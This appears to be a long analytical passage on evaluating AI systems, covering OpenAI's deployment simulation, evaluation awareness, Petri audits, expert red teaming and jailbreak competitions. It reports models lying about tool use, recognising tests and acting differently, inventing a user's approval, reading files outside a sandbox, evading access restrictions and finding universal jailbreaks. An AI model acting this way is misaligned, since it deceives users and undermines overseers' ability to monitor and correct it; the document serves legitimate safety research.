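Jenne, Brown and colleagues came closer to a natural sample in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026). They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried them first. A stronger version, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, tried the remaining ones, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still left after that.

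| Model | Conjectures tried | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures. Another copy of the same model reviewed these answers and passed 84% of them, or about 105, which is just over half of the sample. Each attempt typically cost a dollar or two. The true share may be lower, because a model can overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Even so, an "open problem" drawn at random is clearly much easier than one on Bloom's list.

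Part of the reason is that many conjectures in papers have had little attention. Others contain slips. One of the models' counterexamples was a graph with a single vertex, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. About 60% of the counterexamples from the first two models that passed review were standard examples that a specialist would try early on, while those from GPT-6 Astra Pro typically took more work.

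People misstate problems in their research too, so a random sample of real conjectures has some of the same faults as miniF2F and FrontierMath. Lean could confirm that the single-vertex graph disproves the conjecture as written, but a mathematician would still have to decide whether the intended conjecture remains open.

Open problems also become less useful as tests once somebody solves them. The local smoothing proof is now public and may enter the training data of the next models. Epoch AI plans to remove from its Erdős test any problem that was solved before a model's training data ends. The comparison would then rest on problems that earlier models had failed to solve, and this selection would bias it.

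## Do hard safety prompts predict how models behave in use?

Chess programmers could use engine ratings to check whether test positions predict playing strength. A chatbot's developer can similarly compare the results of safety tests run before a release with how the model behaves with users afterwards. OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 models, and one of the tests was a set called Challenging Prompts.

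Challenging Prompts are hard cases that OpenAI took from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The company introduced them because its older tests had become relatively saturated, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model. OpenAI warns that failure rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed reply to 5.7% of the prompts about hate, but OpenAI's grader flagged hateful content in only 0.039% of the model's replies to users.

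Such a test could still be useful if it showed whether a new model will behave better or worse than the last one. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI examined this by comparing Challenging Prompts with a natural sample of conversations.

### How does deployment simulation work?

They call their method of replaying past conversations *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
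2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The researchers freeze the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and calculate how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, they apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

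Suppose a user asks whether a train runs on Sundays, and the current model looks up the timetable before answering. The simulation deletes that answer, and the new model writes its own. If the new model claims to have checked the timetable but didn't, the grader records a lie about tool use.

The grader was another model, GPT-5 Thinking. It checked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. About 700,000 of the study's roughly 1.3 million conversations were with GPT-5.4 after its release. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to those.

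Since the same grader produces both the forecast and the result, an accurate forecast shows only that OpenAI can predict what the grader will flag. If the grader misses some kind of deception before release, it will probably miss it afterwards, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### Which test predicted the direction of change?

OpenAI had Challenging Prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content. The model changed three times, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2, then to GPT-5.4, so there were 27 cases in which each method could predict whether a rate would rise or fall.

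| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation was clearly ahead on the large changes. On the small ones, both methods did little better than a coin toss.

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were about extremism. All four models had perfect scores on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. In real use, the grader flagged 0.1 extremist replies per 100,000 with GPT-5, then 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 with the three later models. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

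Much of the simulation's advantage therefore came from one saturated set of prompts. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that this newer model failed 7.5% of the extremism prompts, so they were still useful for at least one later model. Tests built from hard cases can also count allowed responses as failures. In the same results, GPT-5.5 scored only 86.8% on hate, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

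Challenging Prompts can also get the direction of each change right and still give a misleading picture over several releases:

| | Failed hate prompts | Hateful replies per 100,000 in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

GPT-5.4 failed about a third as many of these prompts as GPT-5.1, but it produced hateful content about as often in use. One possible reason is that the prompts came from older models' failures, so they may miss the ways a newer model fails. Users may also have started asking for different things.

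### Was the simulation better than assuming nothing would change?

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Williams and colleagues measured errors as ratios, and OpenAI reports that the median error across the GPT-5 models was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast of 15 or 6.7 is off by that much. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 over 60 pairs.

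As with the chess rating lists, the wide range makes this correlation look more impressive than it is. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, so a forecast that copied the previous model's rates would also correlate strongly with GPT-5.4's actual rates.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with that forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its overall score was no better. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time.

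The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasises the large changes because they matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows before the release which rates will change this much. Selecting them afterwards also favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every one of them.

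The forecasts for individual behaviours varied widely in quality. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

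The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which no forecast based on the old rate could have done. It also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, but they increased. Both behaviours are common enough to strongly influence the overall score, and their effects on it nearly cancelled out.

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of this behavior for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Anyone relying on it would have thought the problem had almost disappeared, when it had tripled.

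### Where did the large errors come from?

A forecast can fail because users' conversations change after the release or because the simulation doesn't run the model as the real product does. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own post-release conversations. Any difference from GPT-5.4's real behaviour then had to come from the simulation or from chance.

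Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspected they had run the model with different software from ChatGPT's, and have since addressed this. The 21-fold error may therefore be due more to an early version of the method than to the method's limits.

Changes in the conversations mattered less, but better engineering won't remove them. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during those weeks, so users weren't the only cause of this variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period, but they suggest sampling the most recent ones instead.

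The method may also reveal problems that no existing test covers. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it in a simulation of that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so the researchers concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. That conclusion depends on the search detecting anything that appeared at least ten times.

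### How much does OpenAI's test of its own method prove?

OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The researchers looked at the real rates the next day. They therefore finished the forecasts in the main analysis after the release, but without knowing the results.

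The researchers then found two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. One had made the estimates from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been, and the other was a wrong figure for how often GPT-5.2 invented facts. The table counts the behaviours for which the simulation gave the better forecast. Each p-value is the chance of an overall score at least this favourable to the simulation if neither method were better.

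| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | p | Against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues no longer treat the advantage over Challenging Prompts as a confirmed prediction, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

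The comparison also depends on how the researchers converted scores on Challenging Prompts into rates. For each kind of content, they fitted a line to the logarithms of three earlier models' test scores and real rates. A line has two adjustable numbers, so three points provide little check on its fit. For example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, and the line estimated 0.7 disallowed replies per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. A better conversion might have narrowed the gap, although it is hard to estimate a rate from a perfect score with any method.

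OpenAI designed the method, the grader and the comparison, and outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. The company was open about the unfavourable results, but an independent evaluator might have chosen a stronger competitor.

The study did not directly test prompts that experts write from scratch, so its evidence about them is only indirect. Williams and colleagues considered Challenging Prompts a strong substitute because they at least come from real use. That is a reasonable guess for estimating rates, since an expert's prompts may be even less like ordinary messages. But an expert who knew how a new model had been trained might foresee a change that a collection of old failures would not reveal.

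OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the simulation again to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests how realistic the simulation is, but not how well it predicts the behaviour of a model that nobody has used yet, which is harder.

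### Does the method work for coding agents?

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and their results depend on files and online services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. To test whether the simulation was realistic, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

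Later simulations were slightly easier to spot, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5.6 simulation predicted that the new model would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw similar increases when its own staff used the model. This supports the method, but some of the conversations in the simulation came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction wasn't purely a forecast.

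For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published results from both simulated traffic and tests that it had designed to provoke misbehaviour:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target that was off limits during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Took a seriously objectionable action in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

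Astra did better than its predecessor on all three tests. Misbehaviour fell by about half in simulated traffic, whereas it disappeared in the hacking test. Despite its better overall record, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than its predecessor in the simulated tasks. OpenAI notes that its staff's coding differs from what customers do, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

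### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

Independent evaluators rarely have access to a company's user conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the original study, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People had agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

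They took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply, and compared how often 19 kinds of misbehaviour appeared with the real rates. By the rule of three, a sample of this size has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs in 3 of 100,000 replies.

For the three models in the original study, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. Individual errors could be much larger. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so if the forecast was 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. Williams and colleagues also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour. These predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

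These results help distinguish common problems from rare ones, but they are too imprecise to show whether a new model is slightly safer than the old one. WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, even though the people in them had been talking to models that didn't do this.

It did worst on six behaviours related to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. A weakness here would be unsurprising in any case, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

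Outsiders usually can't see a model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before its reply) either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But forecasts of how often models conceal uncertainty became about three times worse, because it is hard to tell from a confident answer alone that the model had doubts.

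### Why did ordinary chats and invented scenarios rank models alike?

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking flagged replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios.

The model rankings from Petri and WildChat were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973, where 1 means the same order. They differed on only two of the 55 possible pairs of models. This is surprising because Petri is designed to provoke behavior like deception and resistance to human oversight, while many WildChat users only wanted a short answer to an ordinary question.

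One explanation Sheahan and Carroll offer is that a model's behaviour in ordinary chats reflects a general tendency that also affects how it acts when the stakes are high. If so, evaluators could learn something from natural samples about dangers that almost never occur in them.

Their more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults. A model can lose points in an invented scenario for making up facts or following instructions badly, just as it can in a normal chat. If so, both tests would measure general quality, and neither ranking would show which model is most likely to do something catastrophic. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, but comparing the models only on Petri's most serious failures would help to decide.

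Release dates may also explain some of the agreement. Both sets of scores follow similar trends over time, and if newer models generally do better on both tests, the rankings will be similar even if the tests measure quite different things. Comparing models released within the same few months would be more informative.

The judge, an OpenAI model, may also bias the results by being lenient towards models that follow the same policies. Repeating the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 could share the bias. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that Petri may give the fairer view of competitors' models. They had to infer some of the model names on the published Petri chart from release dates.

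### Can models tell a test from real use?

A test is less useful if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. *Evaluation awareness* can mean a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its reasoning that it is. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

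Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same task, using transcripts it had produced. They also used a monitor to check the original chains of thought for *metagaming*, reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model's work.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
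| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software issues) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 16.91% |

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every test as a test, including private ones that were unlikely to be in its training data. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the errors were mostly understandable, because in many of those conversations users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

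The SWE-bench result shows that a test built from real problems can still look like a test. The benchmark's tasks come from issues that people reported on GitHub, a website for sharing code, though OpenAI's summary of the study describes the benchmark as consisting mainly of synthetic examples. GPT-5.2 seems to have recognized the tests by their format, since its reasoning often mentioned exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

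The study didn't measure how often GPT-5.2 recognised Challenging Prompts as tests. OpenAI says that drawing tests from its users' conversations avoids this recognition problem. That is plausible if the prompts keep their original wording, but people chose them because they were difficult, and an unusually provocative request may look like a test even when a real user wrote it.

A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about being tested during the task. GPT-5.2 could identify AIME problems almost every time but reasoned about grading in under 2% of them, presumably because getting a good grade only requires solving the problem. In the tests for scheming, it explicitly mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 27% of transcripts, but most of these came from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. It never mentioned this possibility in 8 of the 15 tests.

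### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's reasoning. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. When the researchers removed statements that the situation might be a test from a model's chains of thought, the model secretly broke rules more often. When they inserted such statements into other chains of thought, it did so less often.

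These effects were clear but far from complete. The model may have had other reasons for behaving well, or it may have remained suspicious without writing it down. When Anthropic weakened internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model similarly mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn considers this consistent with a causal effect, though weakening those signals might also have changed other things.

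A model's awareness of being tested can also grow during training without anyone intending it. In one large training run, the share of test transcripts that mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a smaller run, researchers removed all the training examples that mentioned tests, but the model still mentioned being tested more often afterwards. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its earlier models.

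This makes realistic scenarios harder to write. Hobbhahn recalls a scenario about the successor of an OpenAI model from the o4-mini series. The model treated o4 as nonexistent and confidently predicted that the next model would be called GPT-5, so Apollo had to rewrite the test to match these errors. Even when an expert gets all the facts right, the model may treat the scenario as invented.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret than those for earlier models. Apollo found that 41% to 51% of the model's samples mentioned being tested, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that, given this much awareness of testing and only three days to test the model, a low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

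The problem was smaller in the simulated coding tasks. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Other models produced the original sessions, so part of the increase may come from Astra's own habits. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain Astra's lead in the simulation.

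A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than it would in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger.

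But a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies had claimed that parts of a real environment were simulated before they acted outside their task. The institute was still running experiments on how much Astra's beliefs affected its actions.

All of these measurements depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought, and Astra has more control over that than its predecessors. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought also reveals less of its misbehaviour. Hobbhahn worries that attempts to reduce evaluation awareness may only make it less visible, and evaluators would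 have trouble telling whether this had happened in a model like Astra.

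## What does expert red teaming find that ordinary traffic does not?

A sample of ordinary conversations may not include anyone trying to make a biological weapon. If it did, the grader would have to judge whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. OpenAI says its traffic simulation supplements red teaming and targeted tests, which it still considers necessary for rare and severe risks.

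Specialists can create such conversations and judge the answers. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it asked experts in biological and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They generally used an earlier version without the usual safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, no expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time.

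The experts also found serious mistakes in the model's plans. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or so, and some figures were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. A grader without this knowledge could easily mistake a confident but useless plan for a dangerous one.

Another exercise found a smaller advantage for specialists. Five teams of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease with help from an AI model. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. The best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. But the specialists noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model hadn't mentioned. Five teams are too few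 to show how much specialist knowledge helps.

### Can past conversations reveal new abilities?

GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown software vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular. Sol's users had little reason to keep giving it tasks it couldn't do, so replaying their conversations might give Astra few chances to show its new ability. A specialist can set the harder task directly.

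Testing with an older model can also miss problems. During Mythos 5.1's training, people at Anthropic noticed that some practice tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. The company had checked these tasks beforehand, but it used older models that couldn't find some of the loopholes. It later judged that about half of its computer-use tasks encouraged cheating or made it possible.

Ordinary use also reveals problems. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards. In one case, the model needed a user's approval for a deletion and invented a quotation of the user giving it. The model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. A red team could have tested for invented approvals only if someone had thought of them.

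Specialist tests also carry risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside evaluators' security tests. Those models had weaker safeguards than the models ordinary users get, so the incidents show what the models can do but not how often they would do it in normal use.

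### Who finds which weaknesses?

In 2022, Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attacks on its models by a few hundred crowd workers. Public competitions have since collected far more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents violate their policies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes another on *indirect prompt injections*, instructions that an outsider plants in material an agent reads.

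Anthropic also hired companies to test Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Trajectory Labs tried to get working *exploits*, which are ways to take advantage of software flaws. 10a Labs used manual and automated prompts. Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming competitions, used an automated attacker called Shade.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 2,000 competitors | 22 models | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes |
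| 464 competitors | 13 models | 271,588 chats | 8,648 successes |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,500 requests in 74 hours | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | No output usable as a weapon |
| Shade | Fable 5.1 | 200 harmful or borderline questions | Useful information on 2 |

The success rates in the two competitions, 3.4% and 3.2%, are not very comparable because the models and tasks were different. In the second competition, people could also try several times before submitting an attack. Its success rate is 12.8% when calculated from the 67,634 submissions instead of the chats.

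Competitions produce a wide variety of attacks, some of which also work on models outside the competition. Specialists often look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of such work by UK AISI, which found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak may be more serious than thousands of isolated successes, but a count of weaknesses would include it only once.

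UK AISI also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that the test took about six hours.

For some harms, members of the public have the relevant expertise. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise in Singapore that looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Someone who grew up in one of those countries may recognise an insult that a safety researcher elsewhere would miss. The paper also describes a pilot for the US standards institute NIST that was open to any adult living in the US and enrolled 457 people to test three models.

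### How does Petri turn one paragraph into many conversations?

Writing a realistic test by hand can take a long time, because an agent may need documents, emails and working tools. Petri automates most of this. A person writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of the situation to test. It might describe a company where the model has to summarise documents for a meeting, with evidence of wrongdoing among them. Petri then works roughly as follows:

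1. An *auditor* model plans the test and invents the necessary background and tools.
2. The auditor plays the user, makes up the tools' results and adapts to what the tested model does.
3. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. A *judge* model scores the transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones.

Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 seeds on 14 models. In the company scenarios, some models tried to report supposed wrongdoing to outsiders, even when it was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The researchers then changed one detail at a time. Removing the model's explicit freedom to act on its own usually reduced this behaviour the most. Such experiments would be much more work if people had to build each version by hand.

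Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditors each used every seed once, which gave 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored every transcript. But these transcripts came from only 181 ideas. Another auditor may explore an idea differently, but is less likely to find a problem on a subject that no seed mentions.

The choice of seeds can also favour familiar failures. Anthropic suggests trying draft seeds on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and dropping those that seem unlikely to be informative. This avoids wasting tests, but it could remove a scenario that only a future model would fail.

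Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic by hiding opportunities for misbehaviour among more ordinary material, and some models then took fewer surprising actions on their own. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunities. A lower score therefore didn't always mean that a model had chosen not to misbehave.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 built-in seeds and names UK AISI's red team as a partner.

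Anthropic used a similar but much larger audit for Mythos 5.1, with about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios and 4,100 sessions. The judge scored nearly every transcript for every trait, including traits unrelated to the scenario. If only 21 of the 2,100 scenarios gave a model a chance to commit fraud, a model that took every chance would commit fraud in just 1% of all scenarios. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models.

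### How much do red teams miss?

The overlap between two teams' findings can help estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and another finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all weaknesses, there are 15/0.3 = 50 in total. Together the teams found 29, so both missed the other 21.

Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. But both teams will probably find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Outsiders can rarely do even this rough calculation for AI models, because developers keep many findings secret to protect their systems.

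A few incidents show that outside teams find things a developer's own tests miss. While testing Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners found that in one of thousands of trials, the model had read files outside its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic says that its internal evaluations had not caught this or the more serious incidents in earlier hacking tests. These cases don't show how much the findings of outside teams and developers overlap in general, because problems that both find attract less attention.

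The tests also cover some languages and situations much better than others. Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, but most sessions in its behavioural audit are in English. Anthropic also lists very long tasks and groups of cooperating agents among the audit's weak points.

Anthropic asked another model, Claude Mythos 5, to review its findings, and the review mentioned thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise the rarest ones well. Expert scenarios make a failure more likely to appear, but not necessarily often enough to measure.

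### Do experts agree on what is harmful?

Experts can disagree strongly about the same model. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. They may have worked on different problems, so the gap doesn't directly measure disagreement over the same answers. Still, averaging the three ratings would hide what the two chemists found that the third did not, which is the most important information.

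Published sets of harmful requests can also be unclear. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten requests that an earlier study had labelled as forbidden political activity. They judged that OpenAI's policy clearly forbade answering one and clearly allowed answering two, and that the other seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported that over 80% of attacks in this category succeeded on two OpenAI models. Many of those successes may have been answers that the models were allowed to give.

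A developer and a red team may count the same session differently, depending on whether they judge each reply or the final result. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures by Fable 5.1. Anthropic decided that one was a vulnerability repair, which its policy permits, and that the other ten consisted of requests it also permits. In four of those ten sessions, though, the testers eventually got a working exploit with a second model's help.

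### How quickly do fixed tests wear out?

Five recent Claude models gave harmless replies to Anthropic's single requests about child safety at least 99.9% of the time, so this set is close to saturated. Anthropic also has experts write plans for longer conversations, which another model follows while playing the user. Without extra instructions from a developer, the five models behaved appropriately throughout 84% to 89% of these conversations. This leaves room for improvement, but the margins of error are too large to show which model is best.

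Other tests have also become saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to show further improvement. Anthropic has retired CyberGym, a hacking test, for this reason. It also called its latest result on political influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to be saturated.

Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 competition attacks that worked well across several models. Models that took part in the competitions tend to do worse on it, because people had tailored many of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that did not take part. On this benchmark, an attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1.

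Results can change greatly when the attacker improves. Gray Swan trained two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios and gave each 200 attempts per scenario. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded without the products' special protection against prompt injection:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
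| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 had the second-best result against the earlier attacker and the worst against the stronger one. A buyer who had seen only the results against the earlier attacker might have chosen it over Fable 5.1, wrongly expecting it to resist the stronger attacker better too.

The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect the older Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's safeguards passed many requests to that model and all the successful attacks in this test were on Opus 4.8's replies. Anthropic also considers the stronger attacker unrealistic, because it had trained on the test scenarios and real attackers usually don't know their target so well. With the special protection turned on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell to 12.8%.

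Defences that passed fixed sets of attacks have failed once testers adapted their attacks, as happened with the repairs to the Go program KataGo. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers.

### Does a safer model refuse too much?

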